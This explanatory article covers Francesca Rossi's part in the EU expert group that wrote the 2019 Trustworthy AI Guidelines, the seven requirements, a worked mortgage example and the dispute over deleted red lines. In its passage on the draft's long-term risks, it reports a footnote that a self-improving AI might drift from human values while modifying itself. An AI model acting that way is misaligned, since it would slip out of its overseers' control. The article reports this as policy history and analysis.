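# Francesca Rossi on the EU High-Level Expert Group and the Trustworthy AI guidelines

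## What was the EU's expert group on AI, and what was Rossi's part in it?

In June 2018, the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed 52 people to the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) to advise it on AI. The group's two main documents were the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, published in April 2019, and a set of policy recommendations to the EU and its member states, published that June. The Guidelines are voluntary. The AI Act, the EU's binding law on AI, came later and drew on the group's work. Francesca Rossi, an Italian computer scientist who leads IBM's work on AI ethics, was one of the group's members.

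Rossi studied computer science at the University of Pisa, where she took a doctorate in 1993 and was an assistant professor until 1998. She then moved to the University of Padua and became a full professor there in 2001. Her research was technical, much of it on constraint programming (finding solutions that satisfy a set of stated conditions) and on how to represent preferences in a computer. In *Francesca Rossi*, an IBM company profile, she says that a year among scholars from the arts and humanities at Harvard's Radcliffe Institute in 2014–15 turned her towards ethical questions in AI. She joined IBM Research in 2015 and became the company's AI Ethics Global Leader in 2017, a title she still holds. She gave up the Padua chair in 2018, the year the expert group first met. She is also an IBM Fellow and co-chairs the company's internal AI Ethics Board, which she set up.

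### Why the Commission wanted a group, and whom it chose

The Commission presented its AI strategy in April 2018 at the request of the European Council, which brings together the EU's heads of state and government. The strategy had three aims: more investment, preparation for social and economic change, and an adequate ethical and legal framework. The fullest account of what came next is *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019), by the lawyer who coordinated the expert group for the Commission. Smuha explains that governments and other bodies were by then issuing so many sets of ethical principles for AI that an organisation working across the EU could hardly tell which to follow. The Commission wanted one European text that was more practical than another list of principles, with concrete steps for the people who build and use AI systems.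 Smuha is an insider and defends the group's work, but she is specific about procedure, and the group's own papers confirm much of what she reports.

The European Commission's *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members*, issued in March 2018, set out the terms of membership. At that stage the Commission planned to have no more than 30 members. Individuals who applied in a personal capacity had to act independently and in the public interest, and declare any conflict of interest. Others could apply to represent an interest shared by several organisations, such as that of consumers. Companies, universities, trade unions and other organisations could also apply for a seat and name the person who would fill it. The Commission looked for good English and competence in AI or a related field such as law, ethics or economics. It promised a balance of know-how and interests, but set no quota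 for any sector.

About 500 people applied, according to VentureBeat's *European Commission names 52 experts to its AI advisory board*. The Commission took 30 men and 22 women, and their employers included Google, SAP, Bosch, Bayer and IBM. The EU's commissioner for the internal market later gave the European Parliament a count by sector. Breton (2022), in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*, put the final membership at 50:

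| Sector | Members | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 23 | 46% |
| Academia | 17 | 34% |
| Civil society | 6 | 12% |
| Government agencies and public authorities | 4 | 8% |

Industry was the largest bloc, with just under half of the members, nearly four times as many as civil society. Critics held this against the Guidelines, while Breton defended the number, saying the Commission needed companies of different types and sizes from different sectors. These figures are for the group at the end of its life. The mix in June 2018 may have differed a little, because some members left and the Commission replaced them from a reserve list, with people of a similar profile where it could. AlgorithmWatch, a civil society group that studies automated decision-making, gave up its membership in October 2018.

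### How the group worked

The Commission's department for digital policy, DG Connect, provided the secretariat and convened the meetings. The attendance list in the European Commission's *Minutes of the 1st Meeting* (2018) shows that 44 of the 52 members, including Rossi, attended the first one, in Brussels on 27 June 2018. Officials divided the members into two working groups, one for the ethics guidelines and one for policy and investment. They also announced the chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a member of the group.

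The *Rules of Procedure of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* required the full group, rather than either working group alone, to adopt every document, by consensus as far as possible. If consensus failed, a simple majority would decide, and anyone who had voted against or abstained could attach a statement of reasons. By the autumn the members were also working in smaller subgroups. The group's agenda for 8 November, *AI HLEG Meeting* (2018), lists six of them working on the same morning, each with two leaders. Their subjects included "red lines", meaning things that nobody should do with AI, as well as business impact, research, and data and infrastructure.

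The members met in person nine times before they adopted the Guidelines. Smuha describes a nine-month schedule that was tight for 52 members with two reports to write, and that many people criticised, including some in the group. Members also had trouble with vocabulary, since a word like "bias" means different things to computer scientists and ethicists. The most persistent disagreement was about artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical machine able to learn any intellectual task a human can. Some members wanted the Guidelines to treat it as a long-term risk and others did not, and they were still arguing in the last hour of the last meeting.

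### From the first draft to the final checklist

The Commission had originally asked for a draft in the summer of 2018. The group published one on 18 December, together with a paper defining AI. The public consultation ran until 1 February 2019 and drew more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018).

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) gave trustworthy AI two components, technical robustness and an "ethical purpose" that included respect for the law as well as for moral principles. Many commenters objected that this blurred ethics and law. At worst, they thought, it looked like ethics washing, the use of ethical declarations to put off binding rules. In response, the group had a small legal task force review the document to remove that risk. The final version has three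 components (lawful, ethical and robust), which makes obeying the law a separate condition. The group also dropped the draft's ambition of trustworthy AI "made in Europe", because commenters wanted the framework to cover any system used in Europe, wherever its makers were.

The final Guidelines appeared on 8 April 2019, with seven requirements for AI systems instead of the draft's ten. The Commission welcomed them the same day in a formal Communication. It has around 700 active expert groups, by Smuha's count, and rarely devotes a Communication to something one of them has written. The endorsement did not make the Guidelines binding or turn them into the Commission's own document.

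The assessment list, a questionnaire organisations use to check their own systems against the seven requirements, took longer. The members were reluctant to release it untested, but the deadline left no time to try it on a few real cases first, as they had planned. They published a provisional version and persuaded the Commission to run a trial. Organisations tested the list from 26 June to 1 December 2019 and gave feedback through a survey, interviews and the European AI Alliance, the Commission's online forum for public discussion of AI. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) records that the group presented the revised list, known as ALTAI, in July 2020.

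### What the group told governments to do

The group published 33 policy recommendations for the EU's institutions and member states on 26 June 2019, the day the trial began. WiredGov's *AI HLEG publishes recommendations for Trustworthy AI* (2019) lists the four areas where the group expected trustworthy AI to do the most good: society at large, the private sector, the public sector, and research. Some of the recommendations are industrial policy, such as a single European market for trustworthy AI and measures to make Europe more competitive.

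The members asked for rules whose strictness depends on the harm a system could do. They also wanted the EU to map the laws that already applied to AI, according to Agence Europe's *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence*. For systems that could have a significant impact on human lives, they urged the EU to consider legally requiring a record from which others can reconstruct what the system did, openness to audit, and oversight before the system is put into use. Smuha points out that this would turn requirements from the voluntary Guidelines into binding law. Less than three months after writing the Guidelines, the experts were therefore telling the Commission that a voluntary text might not be enough for some systems.

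They also named uses of AI that they did not want in Europe. Agence Europe's *Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence takes a position on sensitive issues* reported that the group opposed mass surveillance, lethal weapons and the scoring of citizens. In the Guidelines, the group had described these as "critical concerns" that needed careful thought. In the recommendations, it went further and called on the EU to explore binding rules for them. Smuha mentions two related proposals, for AI systems to identify themselves as AI to the people who deal with them and for a right to information about government decisions that rely on AI.

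### What can be traced to Rossi

IBM soon claimed a part in shaping the Guidelines. Todorova, an IBM government-affairs executive, wrote in *Ethics as a competitive advantage in the booming artificial intelligence industry* (2019) that the company "played an active role in shaping the guidelines" through Rossi's nomination and participation. In a similar statement in Computable, a Dutch-language trade publication, IBM described itself as one of the few companies with an integral role and Rossi as closely involved. In the same article, Martin Jetter, the head of IBM in Europe, said that many of the principles in the Guidelines had long been central to IBM's AI policy.

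These are IBM's statements about itself, and Todorova's appeared in a post on how ethics can help a business compete. Neither identifies a passage Rossi drafted or a proposal she made. Jetter's remark is weak evidence of influence because transparency, fairness and human control were already widely discussed by 2019, and a company could find its own principles in the Guidelines without having put them there.

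It is unclear whom Rossi represented. She would have sat on IBM's behalf if the company held the seat as an organisation and nominated her, but she would have had a duty to act independently of it if she applied in a personal capacity. Todorova's word "nomination" suggests a company seat, but Todorova also writes that the Commission selected Rossi, and the minutes of the first meeting give members' names without their employers or the basis of their appointment.

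There is no sign that Rossi was a rapporteur, one of the members responsible for drafting a part of the text and reporting on it. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019) lists Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of that technology-industry association, as co-rapporteur for the assessment list. The November agenda gives the first names of the six morning subgroups' leaders, and none is Francesca. IBM would have had good reason to advertise a rapporteur's post, but in 2019 it mentioned only Rossi's nomination and close involvement. She may still have had a smaller drafting job that nobody recorded.

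It is more tempting to look for Rossi's influence in the group's separate definition of AI. At the first meeting someone asked what the group should count as AI. Commission officials answered that the members should not spend all their time on that question, but were free to work on a definition alongside their main tasks. They were doing so by September, as the agenda for the meeting on the 20th, the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *AI HLEG Meeting* (2018), includes a report from an "AI Definition Workstream". The resulting document, the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *A definition of AI* (2018), explains an AI system as one that perceives its surroundings, reasons about what it perceives, decides on the best action towards a goal that people have set, and then acts. Its running example is a cleaning machine that has to work out from a camera picture whether the floor is dirty.

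Much of that paper's survey of AI techniques covers knowledge representation, reasoning and optimisation, all subjects on which Rossi has published. But no author's name appears on the paper, and the September agenda does not show who led the work. The group included other computer scientists, any of whom would have known the standard textbook the paper relies on. It is unclear whether Rossi wrote some of the paper, commented on it, or only approved it with everyone else.

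The gaps exist because the group's rules made its deliberations confidential. The minutes of the first meeting include remarks by Commission officials and give the officials' names, but they list members' questions and objections without names. An outsider can therefore see that a member raised consumer protection or European competitiveness, for example, but not which member did.

The Guidelines also should not be taken as a statement of Rossi's own opinions. The group issued its December draft without prejudice to individual members' views on specific points, and the final version opens with a notice that the members support the overall framework but do not necessarily agree with every statement in it. All of them signed. According to Smuha, any member could have refused to sign and written a dissent, and nobody did, although the group's rules provide for a written dissent only after a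 vote. Rossi's signature is good evidence that she accepted the framework as a whole, but evidence of her view on any particular requirement has to come from what she has written and said under her own name.

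## What do the Guidelines require, and how does Rossi say they should be used?

The Guidelines' three chapters go from the abstract to the practical. The first sets out ethical principles, the second turns them into seven requirements, and the third contains the assessment list. A system has to be lawful, ethical and robust, because none of the three is enough by itself.

Pratesi and Straccia, in *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI by High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, explain what each quality adds. A lawful system complies with the rules that apply to it, such as data protection, consumer and anti-discrimination law. The group took lawfulness for granted and devoted its chapters to ethics and robustness. Ethics matters because the law can lag behind technology or be poorly suited to a problem. Robustness matters because a well-meant system can still hurt people if it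 breaks down or if its makers misjudged the setting where it would be used.

The group drew four ethical principles from fundamental rights, the basic rights that the EU's treaties and Charter protect. Respect for human autonomy rules out systems that deceive or manipulate people. Prevention of harm covers mental as well as physical harm, and requires special care where one side has more power or information than the other. Fairness means sharing benefits and burdens justly and keeping people free from discrimination. Explicability means being open about what a system does and, as far as possible, explaining its decisions to the people they affect, who otherwise cannot contest them. For "black box" models, whose makers cannot say why an input led to a particular output, the group accepted substitutes, such as records that let an auditor trace what the system did.

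### The seven requirements

| Requirement | What it means | The kind of question on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can make informed choices about the system, and someone can supervise it and step in | Have you taken steps to keep users from relying on it too much? |
| Technical robustness and safety | The system is accurate and reliable, withstands attack and has a fallback plan | What harm would follow if its accuracy dropped? |
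| Privacy and data governance | The organisation respects privacy, checks the quality of its data and controls who has access | Can people flag a privacy problem? |
| Transparency | Others can trace and understand decisions, and people know they are dealing with AI | Can you trace which data led to a given recommendation? |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | The system avoids unfair bias and is accessible, and the people it affects have a say in it | Could it affect some groups disproportionately? |
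| Societal and environmental well-being | The organisation considers effects on the environment, work, society and democracy | Could it cause workers to lose skills? |
| Accountability | Auditors can examine the system, someone answers for it, and people it harms can seek redress | Can outsiders report risks or bias? |

The requirements apply for as long as a system is in use. Developers should build them into the design. Deployers, the organisations that use AI in their own business, should make sure that the systems they run meet the requirements, including any they bought from someone else. Everyone else should know about the requirements and be able to ask organisations to respect them.

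After the 2019 trial of the assessment list, the members shortened it, separated legal obligations from recommendations and cut ambiguous adjectives, according to the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*.

### Working through a mortgage system

In *The ethics of artificial intelligence*, a 2020 interview with Rossi in Il Sole 24 Ore, the journalist Guiomar Parada brought up US lenders that use AI to help decide who gets a mortgage. Some of these programs had learned from biased data and produced discriminatory results. Suppose a mid-sized European bank buys an AI system for mortgage decisions from a software company. The system reads an application, estimates how likely the applicant is to repay, and recommends approval or rejection to a loan officer, who makes the decision.

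The bank should assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before it turns to the seven requirements, as Inside Global Tech's *EU High Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020) explains. Discrimination and data protection matter a great deal here, but freedom of assembly, which is also on the list, is barely relevant.

For human oversight, the bank would need to know what its loan officers do with the recommendations. If they accept 99 out of 100 after a glance, the software is in effect making the decision. So the bank should record how often officers overrule the system and how long they spend on each file.

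Robustness depends partly on whether past data still applies. A model trained on loans made when interest rates were low may misjudge borrowers once rates rise, so the bank would have to test it on more recent loans. The bank would also need a way to process applications when the system is down, and protection against brokers who work out which answers get a loan approved.

On privacy, the bank would have to list the data the system uses and justify each item. Bank statements help predict repayment, but they can also reveal a customer's illness or religion. The bank needs to know who can see them, how long it keeps them, and whether the software company gets a copy.

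Transparency requires a record of which data and which version of the model were used for each recommendation. The bank also has to explain a refusal, and different people need different explanations. Rossi makes this point about medicine in *Can You Code Gut Feeling?* (2022), a Carnegie Council podcast interview, where she says that doctors, nurses, patients and auditors need explanations that differ in vocabulary and detail but do not contradict one another. She adds that recipients need training to interpret these explanations. A loan officer who reads that applicants with a certain job history often default should recognize this as a correlation and not tell the applicant that the job history causes default.

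To test for bias, the bank first compares approval rates between groups such as women and men. It must also decide what counts as fair, and software cannot make that decision for it. Suppose that 90% of applicants from group A would repay a loan and 80% of those from group B would. A system that never made a mistake would approve everyone who would repay and no one else, so the approval rates would differ. To make the rates equal, the bank would have to refuse some people who would repay or lend to some who would not.

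The bank's duties to society are vaguer. It might ask how much energy the system uses, whether its loan officers will forget how to judge applications themselves, and whether whole neighbourhoods could lose access to credit. Accountability is more concrete and means having a named person who answers for the system, logs an auditor can read, and a way for a rejected applicant to have someone review the case.

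Some of these duties conflict. To find out whether the system treats ethnic minorities worse, the bank needs to know which applicants belong to them. A bank that takes privacy seriously may never have asked, and EU data protection law allows the use of data on ethnic origin only under narrow conditions. Leaving ethnicity out of the model does not rule out bias, because a postcode can stand in for it. Rossi cites such proxies in the podcast as one reason nobody can fully automate a test for bias. The bank could ask applicants to volunteer the information, or it could guess from names and addresses, but guessing is intrusive and often wrong. The Guidelines place such trade-offs under accountability. The bank should make a choice, write down its reasons and answer for the result. If it finds no ethically acceptable balance, it should not use the system in that form.

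### No pass mark

Once the bank has answered the questions, the group's online tool draws a chart of how well the system meets each requirement and suggests improvements. The tool sets no passing score. According to the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *How to complete ALTAI*, the results rest on the organisation's own assessment and are only meant to show it where to improve. The group's members do not guarantee that a system assessed this way meets the requirements. Organisations can add questions or leave some out to suit their sector. That flexibility is sensible in a list for every kind of AI, but it would also let a careless bank skip awkward questions.

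The scores depend heavily on who fills in the list. In 2026, Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud, in *Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI*, tried it on a product recommender that a Norwegian marketplace for used goods had bought off the shelf. The researchers, whose expertise covered human–computer interaction, machine learning and data protection, each completed the list separately, and two senior employees of the marketplace completed it together. On transparency, one researcher gave the recommender zero and the other two gave it about 3, while the employees gave it about 4. The list has no "don't know" option, so the researchers had to guess when they lacked information. This was a single case, and it cannot show how much of the spread came from missing documents and how much from vague questions or different values. The researchers did find the list useful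 for discussion and for raising concerns they might otherwise have missed. But an outsider would learn very little from a bank's announcement that its mortgage system had scored 4 for transparency.

### Rossi's argument from trust

The Guidelines are voluntary, but two months before they came out, Rossi (2019), in *Building Trust In Artificial Intelligence*, gave companies a commercial reason as well as a moral one for making AI trustworthy. Many of the most successful AI methods need huge amounts of data, are hard to explain and may discriminate. People therefore want to know how a system reaches its decisions, what happens to their data and who is responsible when something goes wrong. Without answers, she argued, many will not trust AI, and so will neither fully adopt it nor benefit from it. The expert group gives a similar reason for using the assessment list, which it presents as a basis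 for "responsible competitiveness".

Rossi's evidence for the link between trust and adoption is weak. She cites an IBM study in which 82% of enterprises were considering AI or already moving ahead with it, although 60% feared liability and 63% said they lacked the skills. These figures show widespread interest despite the worries, and a lack of skills is not distrust. Parada later raised a related problem with her: people give Facebook and Google their data in exchange for free services, and click "accept" on privacy notices that nobody has time to read. Rossi replied that the decision belongs to the person who provides the data, as long as the company clearly states how it will use it. That is a reasonable rule about consent, but with it Rossi effectively accepts that people adopt technology without checking whether they can trust it.

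The mortgage case shows another gap. The bank decides whether to adopt the system, but the applicant is harmed if it is biased. The bank might trust the system completely because it cuts costs and predicts defaults well. The applicant's distrust will affect adoption only if the applicant knows the bank uses AI and can go to another lender.

The more useful part of the article is about trust in the companies that make AI, which Rossi thinks they have to earn by being open about their use of data and their design choices. She describes an IBM proposal for an "AI factsheet", in which developers record a system's training data, performance, handling of bias and tools for explanation. She also describes IBM software that an insurer could use to check its fraud detection for bias. It would flag unusual approval rates, show which factors led to a denied claim, and recommend data to add to the model.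 As an IBM executive, Rossi had an obvious interest in promoting such products. In later talks she has emphasized the limits of software more. *AI ethics, governance, and regulation*, her slides for Japan's communications ministry, includes among its lessons for companies that technical tools are not enough without processes, education and guidelines.

### The list as a diagnosis, and the charge that Europe was slow

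When Parada interviewed her, the group was still revising the assessment list. Rossi described it as a tool companies can use to tell whether their AI is trustworthy and, if it is not, which part of the list they need to work on. Using the list to find what needs work fits the group's instructions well. The bank in the example might find that it has good data protection but no procedure for appeals, and would then know what to fix. The list is not enough to tell a company whether its AI is trustworthy, because it has no pass mark and the Norwegian assessors disagreed so widely.

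Parada also pressed her on whether Europe was acting too late. China had adopted its AI strategy years earlier, and companies were selling AI for everything from simple interfaces to critical infrastructure while the Commission was still talking about trust. Rossi answered that it takes time to notice problems, and more time to agree on solutions with people from other disciplines and other parts of the world. She dated the start of the international discussion to about 2015, when she joined an initiative of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technology. Earlier AI had relied less on large amounts of data and had raised fewer questions about privacy. Given this, she was amazed at how quickly researchers, companies and policymakers had come together.

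This fairly explains why the Guidelines did not appear sooner, but it does not help anyone whom a biased system had already turned down by 2020. Rossi did not really dispute Parada's description of European industry as fragmented. For systems already on the market, she argued instead from the influence of large suppliers.

### Can customers' questions spread good practice?

Parada asked how the good intentions of Brussels would reach small lenders. Rossi said that IBM's customers already ask how it deals with the risk of discriminatory or misleading results. When a company of IBM's size responds with tools and explanations, she said, other suppliers do the same, if only to stay competitive. She called this a "chain reaction" and expected it to spread through whole industries, to customers and to their customers.

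Rossi was in a good position to know what IBM's customers ask, but she named no competitor that had changed its behaviour. IBM's customers are also not typical. As she said in the same interview, they include banks, hospitals and governments, where rules on ethics or data often existed before AI. A bank may ask about discrimination because it could face a lawsuit. In that case the law starts the chain reaction, and the supplier's good example only reinforces it. An online shop with less to fear from a regulator might never ask about discrimination.

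A customer who asks must also be able to tell a good answer from a bad one. Otherwise a supplier that tests carefully for bias has no advantage over one that only claims to. The bank in the example would need to know where the training data came from and whom it left out, how often the system is wrong for different groups of applicants, and what weaknesses the supplier has found in it. The bank would also need notice of updates, since a new version can behave differently. It should be able to test the system on its own past applications before signing, because a system that works well for another bank's customers may not work as well for its own.

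A completed assessment list does not automatically give a buyer any of this. The results are confidential to the organisation that filled it in, so a supplier can withhold a poor one. Senior staff at the Norwegian marketplace could not answer several questions about the recommender's internals. As its technical lead explained to Tokas and colleagues, "we have bought standard off-the-shelf products". The researchers had no training-data documentation, bias analyses or security test results, and they deliberately did not ask the vendor for them because they wanted to work with what a buyer would normally have. The employees found the exercise of very little use because many questions seemed to them to assume a company that builds its own AI. The researchers warn that their scores do not carry over to banking. But a bank that buys a closed product will need the same kind of information, and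 more is at stake in banking than in recommending second-hand goods.

Rossi's factsheet would provide much of what is missing if suppliers handed it over. Suppliers would still write their own factsheets, so a bank would want either the right to check the figures or an independent auditor to check them. Her argument would then be much more plausible, because a careful supplier could prove it was careful and win business as a result.

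### A board that can refuse

The Guidelines' list has no pass mark, so someone has to decide whether a system is good enough. The Guidelines recommend that organisations involve both management and operational staff in using the list. Rossi gives companies more specific advice. In her slides, she calls for a governance body "with the power to make decisions for the company", rather than a forum for discussion. She also advises against leaving ethics to one person or team, and against stopping at principles.

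She draws these lessons from IBM. According to Fortune (2021), she began by gathering 40 colleagues after she joined the company. She told the Carnegie Council that the ethics board that grew out of this was at first mostly a place where people found out what others were doing. IBM later restructured it to make decisions that the rest of the company would adopt. Its members are senior people from every division, from research to legal and marketing, who can put those decisions into effect. At the time of the interview, she co-chaired the board with IBM's chief privacy officer.

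The board reviews products and services that IBM plans to offer to clients. A team with a proposal first talks to a "focal point", the board's representative in its business unit, who refers the riskier cases to the board. The board can approve a proposal, approve it on condition that the contract limits how the client uses the system, or reject it because of the technology, the use or the client. If the mortgage system were an IBM product, the board might insist on a clause requiring a loan officer to make every decision. The board could not watch the officers at work, so the bank would need its own body with the same power to reject.

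The board has also produced a method for finding and reducing bias, training for staff, and a glossary. It wrote the glossary because people in different parts of IBM were using the same words to mean different things. IBM chose not to have an external advisory board on AI ethics. Rossi says the company learns more from working with many outside organisations than it would from a few fixed advisers. IBM now calls its internal board the Responsible Technology Board and has extended its remit to other emerging technologies.

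This arrangement is more demanding than a set of principles on a website, and the power to refuse a contract is its most important part. But nearly everything known about how it works comes from Rossi and IBM, so customers have to rely on IBM's account of how strict the board is. Rossi did not say in either interview how many proposals the board had refused, or name one, and partner organisations do not vote on its decisions.

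## Did company members weaken the Guidelines?

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, sat on the expert group for the European University Association and signed the Guidelines. The week they came out, he wrote in *Ethics washing made in Europe*, an op-ed for the Berlin newspaper Der Tagesspiegel, that they were a compromise he was not proud of, but still the best text on the subject in the world. He blamed industry for much of what was wrong with them.

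### Metzinger's charge

In comments reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the Guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". He said they ignored long-term risks and used rhetoric to cover up hard problems, such as how to explain an AI system's decisions. He also called the term "trustworthy AI" nonsense, because only people can be trustworthy, and argued that robust AI would just help a bad government behave badly more effectively. He thought the term was meant to develop future markets and that the ethics debate was decoration for an investment strategy.

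In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom (2019) quotes Metzinger's praise for the Guidelines' basis in European fundamental values. Haggstrom had worked with Metzinger on passages that never reached the final version. Metzinger found the choice of ethical principles "at least acceptable", but he thought the group had destroyed the substance on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies.

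Metzinger told the journalists Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, that the group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define the red lines. They held several workshops and settled on red lines that included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring as in China, automated identification by face recognition, and AI systems that conceal what they are. Metzinger said that industry members then pushed to delete the term "red lines" from the entire document, and that the word "non-negotiable" disappeared as well.

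Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC, another member, supported this account. She said Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, had made sure that "red lines" were removed from the text. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to the journalists.

The critics also objected to the group's membership. Klöver and Fanta counted only four ethicists among the 52 members, compared with 26 people from companies and their associations. The software company SAP had an employee in the group and belonged to Bonefeld-Dahl's association, and the group's chair sat on SAP's supervisory board. Pachl found it remarkable that the group had no academic expert on data protection.

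### What changed between the draft and the final text

The High-Level Expert Group on AI seems to have dropped the term "red lines", the deletion that angered Metzinger most, before the public saw any text. The subgroup of that name was still at work in November 2018, but the group's December draft used the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI". In the draft, the members admitted that they had not agreed on how far the uses of AI under that heading raised concerns, and they asked the public for views.

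| Subject | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Supports the European Parliament's call for a binding common position; insists that humans answer for all casualties; notes that such weapons can reduce collateral damage | Keeps the support for Parliament; omits both the sentence on casualties and the one on collateral damage |
| Citizen scoring | Rules out systematic scoring by government in one passage; elsewhere treats large-scale moral scoring by public authorities as a concern | Omits the flat prohibition; accepts scoring only if it is justified, proportionate and fair; extends the concern to private actors |
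| Covert AI | A person "always has to know" whether the other party is a machine; warns of manipulation on an unprecedented scale | People "should" always know; omits the warning; includes the right to know in the transparency requirement |
| Long-term risks | Gives three examples, explains each in a footnote, and calls for investment in understanding such risks | Calls for regular assessment in a short passage; mentions the examples only in a footnote, which adds that many consider them unrealistic |

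Metzinger's strongest example is citizen scoring. The draft's chapter on fundamental rights included the sentence "Citizens should never be subject to systematic scoring by government", which was effectively a red line. The final version has no such sentence. But the draft was inconsistent, and five pages later its heading limited the concern to scoring "without consent in deviation of Fundamental Rights". A government could have read that as permission to score citizens who consented. The final text is also stricter in one respect, since it covers scoring by companies.

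The other changes are more mixed. The group dropped two sentences about weapons, one that critics of such weapons would want to keep and one that their defenders would. It softened the wording on covert AI, but made the duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine part of one of the seven requirements. It also dropped the draft's default assumption that people have not consented to being identified by face recognition and similar methods, and asked instead for a clear basis in existing law.

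The concerns were also moved out of the draft's first chapter, where they appeared next to the rights and principles they threatened. In the final version they come after the assessment list, in a closing section that begins with examples of beneficial AI. A company that goes straight to the seven requirements and the assessment list could easily miss them.

The discussion of long-term risks was cut the most. The draft's three examples were AI that has subjective experiences, AI that makes and acts on its own moral judgements, and general AI that improves itself without supervision. According to the footnote on self-improvement, such a system might lose its alignment with human values even if its designers had carefully built them in, because nothing would guarantee that its goals survived each round of changes. The members thought such outcomes very improbable at the time but potentially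 very harmful. None of that reasoning is in the final text. Little of the section was left, though Klöver and Fanta exaggerate slightly when they write that it disappeared completely.

Metzinger was also right about the case studies. In the draft, the group promised to adapt the assessment list to several specific uses of AI, but the final version contains no such lists. The deadline probably explains this omission, though, and it also left the group no time to test the list before releasing it.

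He overstated one point when he told Klöver and Fanta that the document no longer contained any non-negotiable ethical principles. The members wrote that some fundamental rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and that nobody may weigh them against other aims. But they left out a list of uses that violate those rights. Without such a list, a ministry that wants to score its citizens can persuade itself that its system respects human dignity. An explicit ban on government scoring would be much harder to get around.

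In the final text, the group also partly addressed Metzinger's complaint about the word "trustworthy". People who commented on the draft had made the same objection, so the group added a paragraph explaining that the word referred to the people and organisations around a system as well as the technology. This deals with the conceptual problem but not with his suspicion that the term was there to sell AI.

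### Who asked for the changes?

Comparing the December and April texts cannot show whether company members weakened the Guidelines. Between those dates the group worked through the public consultation, met representatives of the member states on 22 January, and heard further points from its own members. Smuha reports that the public comments often conflicted, with some people finding the draft too negative about AI and others finding it too optimistic. The word "never" could have been cut from the passage on scoring because a company, a government or a member of the public objected to it, or because an editor thought the later section covered the subject.

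The evidence that industry members had "red lines" deleted is the word of two participants, Metzinger and Pachl. Both were unhappy with the result, but they came from different organisations and told similar stories, and Bonefeld-Dahl did not deny Pachl's account when she had the chance. Some industry members probably pressed for the deletion and got it, but this does not mean all of them did. Bergmann, who worked for a company, had helped to define the red lines.

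The reported opposition to the passage on long-term risks came from academics. According to Klöver and Fanta, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if the passage stayed in. Smuha adds that members often did not divide by stakeholder group on the most controversial points, including this one. The case against industry is therefore weakest for this part of the draft, which was cut the most.

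Smuha's main defence of the process is the consensus rule, which meant that no bloc could impose its views on the others. This is a good answer to the claim that companies dictated the text, but less so to the claim that they weakened it. A firm prohibition needs nearly everyone's support under such a rule, so a determined minority can hold it up until the others accept something vaguer. The group had 52 members and little time, and "critical concerns" was a heading that people who disagreed about prohibitions could all accept. Companies did not need a majority to get that result, and a group with more ethicists and fewer executives might have produced similar wording if a few members had held out.

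### Members who defended the result, and businesses that disliked it

Andrea Renda, another member, took a much more favourable view that week. In *Europe's Quest For Ethics In Artificial Intelligence*, Renda (2019) called the Guidelines "extremely ambitious" because organisations would test the principles in a large trial. He acknowledged that the many ethical declarations already in circulation were neither binding nor meant to be enforced.

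Bonefeld-Dahl also stressed the trial in her statement for DIGITALEUROPE. She called the Guidelines a breakthrough because such a varied group had produced them, and argued that testing a policy in real life is the only way to avoid unforeseen consequences. That is a reasonable argument for trying out a questionnaire but a weak one for leaving out red lines, because deciding whether governments should give citizens a moral score doesn't require a pilot.

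Some people close to industry thought that even the voluntary text put too much weight on ethics. *Europe Thinks Ethics Is the Key to Winning the A.I. Race* (Meyer, 2019) quotes Eline Chivot of the Center for Data Innovation, an affiliate of a US technology lobbying group. She called competing on ethics rather than on value and accuracy "a losing strategy" and feared that pessimism about AI would turn people against it. She also saw no evidence that the public will trust AI only if someone can explain it, an objection that would apply to Rossi's argument from trust. Yet Chivot liked the trial, which she contrasted with the EU's habit of regulating first and asking questions later. Her approval gives Metzinger some support, because she valued the Guidelines partly for not being a law.

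Other businesses had no complaint. The president of the German digital association Bitkom (2019) wanted the Guidelines to be the basis for every company that develops or uses AI in Europe. Complaints from one side that the text was too strict and from the other that it was too weak show that "industry" did not have a single position, but they do not show that the text got the balance right.

### Did the Guidelines buy time?

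The charge of ethics washing concerns companies' motives, so the Guidelines' wording can settle only part of it. Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019) reports that Metzinger told a conference of university leaders that companies cultivate ethical debates to postpone or avoid regulation. His criticism went far beyond the expert group, and he also attacked the Technical University of Munich for accepting $7.5 million from Facebook for an institute of AI ethics. Christoph Lütge, the institute's head, replied that the outcome matters more than the company's motives.

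Judged by outcomes, the expert group's record on delay is fairly good. Klöver and Fanta reported that its discussion of laws had been on hold since November 2018 because members feared they would not finish the Guidelines in time, and that this suited the companies. But the policy recommendations still came out on time. They went further than the Guidelines and included a call to explore binding rules on the critical concerns. Pachl, a consumer advocate, and Bonefeld-Dahl, the lobbyist she accused of removing the red lines, were jointly responsible for drafting them.

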